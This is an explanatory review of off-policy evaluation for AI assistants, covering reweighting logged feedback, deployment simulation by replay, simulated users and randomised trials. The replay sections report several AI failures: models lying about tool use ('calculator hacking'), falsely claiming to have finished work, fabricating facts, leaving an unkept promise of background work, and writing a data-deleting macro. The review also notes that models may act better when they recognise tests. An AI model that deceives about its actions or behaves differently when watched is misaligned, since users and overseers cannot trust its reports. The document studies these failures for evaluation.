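Chen and colleagues narrow the range by having a language model score every transcript, including those without ratings. They don't need the score to be accurate. They assume only that, among users with the same true opinion and the same recorded characteristics, the score is unrelated to whether the user left a rating.

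An example shows how this helps. Suppose a model marks each of the 10,000 conversations as resolved or unresolved. Among users who clicked, it marks 90% of the satisfied ones and 20% of the dissatisfied ones as resolved. Over the whole log, it marks 76% as resolved. If the same error rates hold for silent users and q is the share who are satisfied, then

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.76,

so q is 80%. The developer gets the right answer without knowing either click rate.

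The assumption would fail if dissatisfied users who click also complain more openly in the chat. Suppose the model marks 40% of the silent dissatisfied users as resolved because they said thanks and left. It then marks about 79.7% of the log as resolved, and the estimate rises to 85%. This error is modest compared with that of the raw 33%, but a larger difference between clickers and silent users would increase it. Chen and colleagues recommend asking the language model about outcomes, such as whether the answer was correct, and leaving out the user's personality or history, which may affect who responds. They also show how to widen the bounds to allow the assumption to fail by a chosen amount.

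With a rating scale of several points, a simple score usually gives a range for the average rating instead of a single value. In one simulation with ratings from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no score, the range was 3.89 to 4.13, and the true average was 3.90. In tests based on real customer-service dialogues, the scores made the ranges about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

### Replies the system never showed

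If the filter blocks every dose draft, a thousand exchanges now contain 400 cautions and 600 stock messages. IPS gives the cautions a weight of 1 and the stock messages a weight of 0, and estimates that 12% of users would be satisfied without the filter. The true figure is still 66%. Reweighting cannot correct this error because the log contains no dose replies.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the error in such cases equals the reward the new system would earn from the unsupported replies, which here is 60% × 90%, or 54 points. The paper also shows that the average weight reveals how much is missing. Here the average is 0.40, so the new system would give unsupported replies the other 60% of the time. Self-normalising hides this signal and produces an estimate of 30%, which is the satisfaction rate for cautions.

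IPS in effect gives every unseen reply a reward of zero. When a thumbs-up counts as 1 and anything else as 0, that is the lowest possible score, so training avoids unseen replies. Training favours them when a thumbs-down counts as −1 and anything else as 0, because zero is then the highest possible score. Training favoured Cursor's broken tool calls for the same reason: a discarded example scored zero, while an honest attempt at a hard task scored below zero. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted their rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, which doesn't change which action is better, the system trained with plain IPS did much worse.

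They compare three remedies. The first is to forbid the new system from doing anything the old one never did. This removes the bias, but it also rules out the best reply if the old system never showed it, so the nurse would never get her dose. It also takes a lot of computation, because the new system has to check every possible action against the old one while it runs. After several rounds of training, it would have to check against all the earlier systems.

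Another option is to fill in the missing rewards. Assuming the worst for every unseen reply is safe but keeps the new system close to the old one. Using a reward model's predictions allows more change, but the result then depends on how well the model extrapolates, which the log can't test. The doubly robust estimator normally corrects the reward model's predictions using logged errors, but an unsupported reply has none, so the estimate depends on the reward model alone.

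The developer can also limit how often the new system chooses unsupported actions, for instance to 10% of the time. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the error from those actions is then at most 0.1. This rules out any improvement that requires choosing unsupported actions more often, but it needs only the propensities of the logged actions, not a reward model.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on image classification and credit-card fraud data, with logging policies that left out a growing share of the actions. Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. The doubly robust estimator and the limit on unsupported actions did well on both datasets. Giving the reward model fewer input features made the doubly robust results much worse but did not affect the limit's results. They recommend the limit for practical use.

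The image task had only ten possible actions, whereas any log is missing nearly all of an assistant's possible replies. The developer therefore has to group replies into kinds before checking whether each kind has support. A broad category such as "gives a dose" can hide that every clear and direct version was blocked.

### Why the weights explode for text

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, so the probability of the reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the weight is also a product. If a new model is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 200-token reply, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A handful of replies can therefore determine the whole estimate, even when the two models are very similar.

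*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) shows that if the logarithm of each token's ratio lies between −L and L, the weight of a reply with T tokens can be anywhere from e^(−LT) to e^(LT). The geometric mean of the ratios stays between e^(−L) and e^L, so using it as the weight would make the reply that should count 17,000 times count only 1.05 times. Many training methods use the geometric mean because it is stable, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it no longer corrects the mismatch between the two models.

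The same paper proposes a compromise for training, in which the weight for each token includes only the ratios up to that token. This removes unnecessary noise without adding bias, since later tokens don't affect the correction for an earlier one. In the example, the 20th token would have a weight of 1.05²⁰, or 2.7, but the 200th would still have a weight of 17,000.

A more common solution is clipping, which lowers any weight above a limit to that limit. *EPIC* (2026) describes it as accepting controlled bias to reduce variance. In the nurse's example with the leaky filter, a limit of 5 would halve the weight of the dose replies and lower the estimate from 66% to 39%. The largest weights belong to replies that the old product rarely showed and the new one would show often. Clipping therefore moves the estimate towards the old product, most strongly for the replies its filters suppressed.

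Clipping can also affect long replies more than short ones. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that whole-reply weights spread out as replies get longer, so a fixed limit affects long replies more and can distort the training objective. If each token's log ratio varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 63% of 25-token replies would have weights between 0.8 and 1.25, compared with about 18% of 400-token replies. If training ignored replies outside that range, the model would learn mostly from short replies.

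### Matching replies by meaning

Two replies can give the same advice in different words, so comparing meanings should show more overlap between an old model and a new one than comparing exact texts. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses this to estimate how good a new model is from human ratings of an older one. It converts each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then weights the old replies so that they resemble the new model's replies as closely as possible.

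This method uses AI judges to score the new replies, then corrects the result using the judges' weighted errors on the old, human-rated replies. It has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator, but its weights don't require token probabilities. This matters when the old replies came from a company that doesn't publish those probabilities, as with the GPT models behind WildChat.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. When they estimated GPT-4's win rate from votes on other models, their average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimate and 41 for weighting alone. A much larger, uncorrected AI judge was off by 15 points. The doubly robust and weighting-only methods had to estimate their weights with a classifier, so part of their error may come from that step rather than from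 weighting itself. In a harder test with only 800 human ratings, the method's advantage over the doubly robust estimate was sometimes under one point, with a standard deviation of about four.

The method assumes that the judges make similar errors on texts with similar embeddings. This is risky in medicine, where "4 grams a day" and "40 grams a day" may have similar embeddings although the second is far more dangerous. The method also requires the old replies to cover the same range of meanings as the new ones, which they won't if a filter has removed a whole topic. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

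### Using the corrections in training

The methods so far estimate how a system would perform, but weights can also change what a model learns. CausalRM (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on clicks, copies and upvotes and makes two corrections.

One correction deals with noise, such as a user hitting the wrong button. If 10% of clicks are wrong in each direction and the true share of approval among clickers is p, the recorded share is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). A recorded share of 66% therefore means a true share of 70%. CausalRM similarly models the errors and adjusts the training loss to make it equivalent to the loss on feedback without errors. The other correction weights each training example by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on that reply.

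Wang, Pan and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, using simulated bias. A correction does well in a simulation if the missing feedback follows the pattern the correction assumes. In a real product, two people who read the same reply can disagree about it and therefore differ in how likely they are to click. A propensity based only on the reply gives them the same weight, so it does not solve the problem of the 80 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down. The gains show that the method works when feedback is missing in a predictable way, but a developer would have to check whether their own users behave like that.

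*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) adapts the doubly robust estimator to pairs of replies. A preference model predicts how often people would prefer the new assistant's replies to the logged ones. The estimator then corrects this prediction using the weighted difference between people's actual choices and the model's predictions. The result is right if either the preference model or the estimate of the system that wrote the logged replies is right. If both are slightly wrong, the main error depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of 0.1 would contribute an error on the order of 0.01.

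They checked this on artificial movie reviews, where they knew the correct answer. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, or the logging model with the base model it was fine-tuned from, or both. The estimates stayed poor only when both were wrong. Models trained with their method beat those trained with seven variants of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) at summarising Reddit posts, winning 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The lead was smaller on general dialogue, where one version of the method only matched standard DPO.

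Xu and colleagues assume that the weights have an upper limit, which excludes replies that the logging policy could never produce. In practice, they clip the weights. Their estimator also needs the probabilities of the whole logging policy, including the filter. A developer who used only the model's probabilities would lose one of the estimator's two safeguards.

Weighting can also help with a mismatch that develops during training. As the assistant improves, its replies drift away from the ones the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during this process, giving more weight to examples that resemble the assistant's current replies. On a summarisation task, the assistant's win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% to 71.7%, as measured by a stronger reward model. A version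 that changed only the penalty for drifting reached 67.5%, so the corrected reward model seems to account for about four of the twelve percentage points gained.

### Small decisions in a real deployment

Reweighting is much more reliable when a system chooses among a few options. Bhargava and Jain (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, use logged lists of replies that people have ranked to estimate, without a new human study, how well another model would match people's preferences. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses logged reactions, along with the similarity between the sentences that different prompts produce, to learn which prompt to give a language model.

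In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied the idea to a health assistant that seven students used over several days. They studied two of the assistant's decisions rather than the text of its replies. It chose which tool to use, if any (web search, code or email), and whether to answer briefly or in detail, which gives eight combinations. Users rated 280 of 350 replies from one to five stars, a far larger share than in an ordinary product.

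The system hadn't recorded its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to reconstruct them. The estimated probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on average for style and 16 for tools. An error of about 16 points can double a weight, as happens when a tool's true propensity is 30% but the estimate is 15%. Ozolcer and Bae also modelled the probability that a user would rate each reply, and included it in a doubly robust estimate of satisfaction. This model separated rated from unrated replies only moderately well, scoring 0.71 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

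The paper's main result was that always using a tool gave the best overall score, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198. Always using a tool also scored slightly lower on satisfaction and on the separate measure of tool success and engagement. It scored higher only on a combined score, which weights these components differently for users with low and high health literacy. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the scores are combined, which is a reason for developers to be wary of it.

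Ozolcer and Bae put more emphasis on differences between users. Heavy tool use seemed to help people with high health literacy and low confidence, and to harm, on both measures, those with low literacy and high confidence. The study split seven people into four groups, so some groups had only one or two members. These subgroup differences are worth testing in a larger study but are not yet established.

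They also state that their method evaluates one turn at a time, and they don't claim that it estimates the value of a whole conversation. If the assistant had used a tool at turn 2, the user might have asked something different at turn 3, but the log contains only the conversation that took place. An analyst can weight entire conversations by multiplying the ratios for each turn, but ten turns with a ratio of 2 each give a weight of 1,024. Long enough conversations therefore cause the same problem as long texts, even in a system with eight options.

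### What the log has to contain

Most of these corrections depend on information that developers can save cheaply at the time and may be unable to reconstruct later.

| What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The propensity of the displayed reply, including the effect of filters and reroutes | Inverse propensity and doubly robust estimates, and the check that weights average 1 |
| Every filter's score and threshold, including for messages that passed | Working out what a different threshold would have blocked |
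| Discarded drafts | Annotators' labels for replies that users never saw |
| Whether a cap, a monitor or the user ended the conversation | Censoring weights |
| Versions of the model, system prompt, filters and interface | Separating periods with different propensities |
| Whether the user could see a feedback button | Telling silence apart from having no chance to respond |

The propensity takes the most care to obtain. A developer can save the probability of each token as the model writes it, along with sampling settings such as temperature, which changes how often the model picks less likely words. If a filter uses a fixed rule to replace some drafts with a stock message, the probability of that message is the combined probability of all the drafts it would replace. The developer can estimate this by generating many drafts for the same prompt and running them through the filter, but can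 do so later only if they have kept the versions of the model and filter that were in use.

Cursor sometimes releases several versions in a day, so a week of its logs may combine replies from twenty or more logging policies. A single set of propensities for that week would be wrong for most of those replies.

Even a complete log leaves out users' reactions to blocked replies. To learn those, the developer has to show such replies to a small random sample of users.

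## Can replaying old conversations with a new model show what the logs hide?

Replay can show how a new model would answer any message in the log, including those where a filter blocked the original reply. It can't show how users would react to the new answer or recreate conversations that a cap or a block prevented.

Replay doesn't need propensities, because the developer generates new replies instead of reweighting old ones. If the nurse's first message is in the log, a developer can give it to a new model a thousand times and count the replies that contain a dangerous dose, even if no user has ever seen a dose.

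### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete the rest.
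2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit that searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

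Let r(X→Y) be the rate of some misbehaviour when model X answers prefixes from model Y's log, and r(X) the rate when X is live. The method assumes that r(X→Y) is close to r(X).

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use.

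Real prefixes also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional safety and capability tests. But in the simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 was answering prefixes from its own log, so these results don't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

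### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and observed rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases. Across these 60 forecasts, the correlation between the two rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15.

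The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the observed rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The published forecasts correlate with those rates at about 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

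Three of the older test's six misses were ties, because none of the models produced extremist content on its prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, while the real rate changed sharply. More importantly, a developer can't tell before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparable cases, the score was 20 to 16.

Replay can also reveal a failure that the old model never had. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers later audited GPT-5.1's replies to prefixes from GPT-5 conversations and found the behaviour, so they could have caught it before release. This was the only new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer problems.

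### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no better overall (p = 0.66). These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
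| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was excellent, whereas a developer who assumed no change would have missed a threefold rise. But the overall score heavily weights common misbehaviour, and the poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled that gain. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

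The forecasts beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute the difference to a fixed bias in their pipeline, which matters most when there is little real change to predict.

The timing also weakens the result a little. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the pipeline and froze new forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts were not significantly better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts were significantly better (p = 0.006), although correcting mistakes in the analysis raised the p-value to 0.047.

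### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because the old prefixes differ from the new ones. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own log once it was live. The ratio of forecast to observed rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ].

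The first factor is the prefix error, since only the source of the prefixes changes. The second is the environment error, since the model and prefix source stay the same and only the replay setup differs from production. Suppose the live rate is 20 per 100,000, replay on GPT-5.4's own prefixes gives 10, and replay on GPT-5.2's gives 15. The prefix factor is 1.5, the environment factor is 0.5, and the forecast is 0.75 of the true rate. The two errors partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either one is small.

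The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a mismatch between the software that generated the replayed replies and the production software. They have since fixed the mismatch. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That figure is the best evidence that old contexts distort a new model's behaviour only modestly. But both sets of prefixes came from the same product, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models have similar policies and safety systems. If the same filter removes the same conversations from both logs, replay gives similar rates on each and the prefix error looks small. The 2.5 therefore measures how much the two logs differ, not what is missing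 from both.

### How much do another model's replies matter?

An average over hundreds of thousands of replies can hide large effects in particular conversations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed users' messages after replacing every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged". The average final score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome. This overstates the effect of history, because trying several positions gives several chances of a lucky improvement. However, the edits still showed a benefit when some conversations were also replayed unedited as a check.

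This matters more for training than for forecasting. A small average effect barely changes a misbehaviour rate, but a preference label applies to a single reply, which may be bad because another model made a mistake earlier in the conversation.

The effect also depends on which models are involved. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early replies in a conversation and another write the last. They tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. On questions about a passage of text, swapping one GPT-5 model for another made almost no difference. But on a test of following accumulated instructions, GPT-5 nano's success rate rose by about 11 points when GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies, so inherited replies can change results even within the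 same model family. Across all pairings on that test, the effects ranged from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 13.

For coding agents, the inherited history includes long chains of reasoning and tool use. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) let a cheaper model start fixing a software bug and then switched to a stronger one. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79.2% of the tasks alone, but 69.2% when it took over from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 60.7% alone. Opus did a little better (72.4%) when it received Haiku's code edits without the record of how Haiku had made them. On a slightly different set of tasks, Haiku solved 54.6% alone and 65.6% after taking over from Opus. Replay from the middle of a coding session can therefore make a strong new model look worse than it is, and a weak one look better.

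Some tests use this effect on purpose. Anthropic has new Claude models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, in which older Claude models sometimes responded badly. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so the test measures whether it can recover from a bad start. Anthropic warns that the test doesn't measure how the model behaves from the beginning of a chat. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how well models call software functions during a conversation, supplies correct earlier turns instead, so a model that copies their style can score better on later turns than it would in real use.

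### Conversations that can't be replayed

The sample in OpenAI's study leaves out conversations that OpenAI doesn't normally train on, such as Temporary Chats and those from business accounts. It also leaves out employees, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts provide little evidence about the nurse if she uploads a patient's chart.

Rare failures are missing too. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

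A turn cap also distorts the forecast. In the earlier example, the risk is 0.2% a turn up to turn 5 and 3% after it, so replaying a capped log gives a forecast of 0.2%. If 30% of replies come after the fifth turn once the company lifts the cap, the real rate is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 3%, or about 1.0%. The forecast is about a fifth of the real rate even if the simulation handles every logged message perfectly.

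If an output filter blocked a reply, the user's message is usually still in the log, so the new model can answer it. The developer has to decide whether to run the filters during the replay. Sheahan and Carroll used OpenAI's full safety systems in both replay and production, so their rates describe the product that users see. Replaying the same prefixes without the filters would show what the model itself writes, and comparing the two runs would show how much the filters hide.

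The message after a block is less useful to replay. The nurse mentioned that she worked on a kidney ward, but only because she had received a stock message. A new product that gave her the dose immediately would never produce that conversation prefix, yet a sample of the old log includes it. If an input filter rejected her first message and the app didn't save it, that message can't be replayed.

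Deployment simulation also regenerates only one reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, which is plausible for common misbehaviour in short chats. This result is less reassuring for failures that build up over many turns, because the earlier replies in each prefix still come from the old model.

Finally, the mix of conversations changes over time. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, which suggests that it is better to sample from the most recent weeks. Williams and colleagues caution that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments during deployment confound this comparison, so some of the variation may come from OpenAI's interventions rather than from changes in what people asked.

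### Replaying sessions that use tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a coding session can contain hundreds of tool calls. The files and services those calls relied on may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% means the judge can't tell the two apart.

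This is a large improvement, although the sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code. The original session also helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one. New kinds of failure may well begin this way, so the simulation may be least realistic in the cases where developers most need it.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 random WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent production data. With WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

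This result is surprisingly good given how old the conversations are. Sheahan and Carroll, who extended the test to five models, found that GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking in response to WildChat messages at roughly the rate seen in production, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote those messages. Individual forecasts are still rough, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the true rate.

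The method's errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks than for the other kinds. These six include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so they offer few chances for a model to misreport a long piece of work.

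Outside auditors also lack the model's written reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the graders, the average error on misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's version of the test, hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

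Public conversations might also fill gaps in a developer's own log, because they took place outside its product. A company with a strict cap on conversation length could replay longer chats from elsewhere, but it would have to assume that its own users would behave like the people in the public data.

### Using a worsening mood to find failures

Replay counts the failures that graders know how to recognise. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find other failures in the original log. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether something ChatGPT did was the cause. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

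Some failures are visible only because the user came back. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, and the user waited for hours before complaining that nothing had arrived. In another, it wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows, and the user returned to report that all the data was gone. A third user grew annoyed after ChatGPT ended almost every message over eight consecutive turns with the same offer of further help. A 5-turn cap would have stopped that conversation before the pattern was complete.

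A search that starts from conversations where the user's mood worsens can miss most violations, even if those conversations are twice as likely as others to contain one. If they make up a tenth of all conversations, for example, they hold only 18% of the conversations with violations. The search also misses users who leave at once and users who are pleased by a bad answer. The judges sometimes notice problems that users miss, but they start from conversations that made a user unhappy.

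The method also depends heavily on the judge. In a separate test with labelled examples, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 at finding real problems without false alarms, and o3 was better than o1.

### Simulated users

When a cap has ended a conversation, a developer can continue it by having another model play the user. The result depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

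Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared user simulators by training assistants with them and then testing the assistants on people. One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model further trained on users' messages from WildChat. In the study, 283 participants each did a writing task over at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57% of the time.

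Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator did not help significantly, but a larger WildChat simulator produced a better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but doesn't behave more like a real user.

Scores by conversation length matter more to a developer interested in late failures. The assistants' scores fell in longer conversations with the WildChat simulator, because its follow-up messages were harder to handle, but stayed about the same with the role-playing simulator. A developer who used a role-playing model to extend capped chats could wrongly conclude that length does no harm.

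The study doesn't test whether either simulator can forecast failure rates. The assistants were small, participants did only writing tasks, and every simulated conversation stopped at five turns. Suh and colleagues also trained their simulator on a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so the simulator had few examples of the hostile users who may cause many late failures.

A developer's own log may be even less suitable for building a simulator. Suh and colleagues' simulator produces a special marker when the user has finished, and it learns when to do this from where real conversations ended. If those conversations came from a product with a 5-turn cap, the simulator would learn to end conversations after five turns, unless the developer treated the capped ones as unfinished.

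Errors also accumulate, because each simulated message becomes part of the context for the next. Suh and colleagues propose starting from real prefixes and simulating only a few turns, which keeps the simulation close to the real conversation. But two simulated turns after a 5-turn cap only reach turn 7, so the replay would still miss a failure that usually appears at turn 20.

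## What do randomised trials and staged changes add?

Randomised trials show how real users react to replies and conversations that the product normally prevents. Reweighting and replay cannot supply these reactions. In a trial, the developer changes a cap, a filter or a model for a randomly chosen group of users. These users and the rest are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce comes from the change. Trials are slow and can expose people to harm, so it matters how much a small trial can achieve.

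### Combining a log, a small trial and a simulator

Jin and Syrgkanis study a developer with three sources of data. In a large log, users chose their own model, so hidden traits such as profession may affect both the choice and the rating. A small trial assigned models at random and collected ratings. A simulator replays stored prompts through the same models.

Let x be the context, meaning everything the model sees. Let a be the model, M its reply and Y the user's rating from 0 to 1. The trial gives the average rating of reply m in context x:

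r*(x, m) = E[ Y | X = x, M = m, trial ].

Their theorem is that the value of model a in that context is

q(x, a) = E[ r*(x, M) ], with M drawn from the simulator's replies for model a.

Averaging q over contexts gives the model's overall value.

Suppose the trial shows that, for the nurse's question, an exact dose satisfies 80% of the people who ask and a caution satisfies 30%. Replay shows that one model gives the dose 70% of the time and the caution 30%, so it would satisfy 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%, of them. If the people who choose that model in the log are mostly clinicians, who like doses more than other people do, its logged ratings will be higher than 65%.

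The formula doesn't use the log, and Jin and Syrgkanis use it only afterwards, to reduce estimation error. With a very large trial, the developer wouldn't need the simulator either, because each model's average rating would be enough. The simulator helps when the trial is small, because ratings of one model's replies can help score similar replies from another.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

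- The trial assigns models at random.
- The simulator produces the replies that the live model would give, and the trial could have shown those replies.
- A given user would judge a given reply the same way in the log, in the trial and after launch.
- Once the context and the model are fixed, nothing hidden about the user affects the reply.
- The trial's contexts are representative of those the developer cares about.

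The second assumption matters most for a filtered product, because if the filter blocks every dose, a trial run on the filter's output would produce no ratings of doses.

### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods on two tasks. They stored real model outputs with their scores, then drew artificial logs and trials from them, so the results test the methods, not the theorem. They measured each method's regret, which is how much worse its recommended model is than the best one available.

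In the first task, 20 systems summarised 48 difficult news articles. An AI judge scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of user weighted those qualities differently. These are the results over 48 settings:

| Method | How it uses the log | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools it with the trial, in a proportion chosen using trial data | 2.04 | 4.8% |
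| OBS-Only | Uses nothing else | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Ignores it | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Starts from its predictions and corrects them with the trial | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Starts from its predictions and pools both sources to correct them | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of replies from it, then fits trial ratings | 5.62 | 77.6% |

No method was best in every setting. With 2,000 log records and 20 trial ratings, an average of one per system, the best log-based methods had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the trial alone. With 200 ratings, the trial alone was slightly better, at 0.0121.

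These gaps are small. EXP-Only ignores the log, yet with 20 ratings its regret changed by 0.003, to 0.0140, in the settings with a larger log, presumably because of chance differences between samples. That change is larger than many of the differences between methods. Using the log alone also came second overall, so the confounding in this benchmark seems to have had little effect on which system looked best, though confounding in a real log could be much worse.

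The second task used patches that coding agents had written for real software bugs, with 2,000 log records and 100 trial ratings. The score depended on whether a patch fixed the bug, how large and how localised it was, and how closely it kept to the issue. Representation-EXP was among the best methods when fixing the bug had little weight in the score, but methods that used the log's outcomes did better once that weight passed about 0.25. Representation-EXP's compact description captured features such as patch size, which explained about 35% of the variation in the score when fixing the bug had no weight but only 8% when it had full weight.

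In 20 of the 25 combinations of weights, the best two methods were within 0.0015 of each other. Jin and Syrgkanis advise developers to confirm any choice with a live randomised trial.

### Why the theorem fails for conversations

The fourth assumption limits the theorem to single replies. Jin and Syrgkanis state that the assumption fails in adaptive or multi-round use, because the user's next message depends on both the last reply and who the user is. After a cautionary reply, the nurse explains her job, while another user gives up. The second reply then depends on a trait that the first prompt didn't reveal.

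Adding her explanation to the context fixes the problem only for the next reply. The value of a whole conversation also depends on how each kind of user responds to each model.

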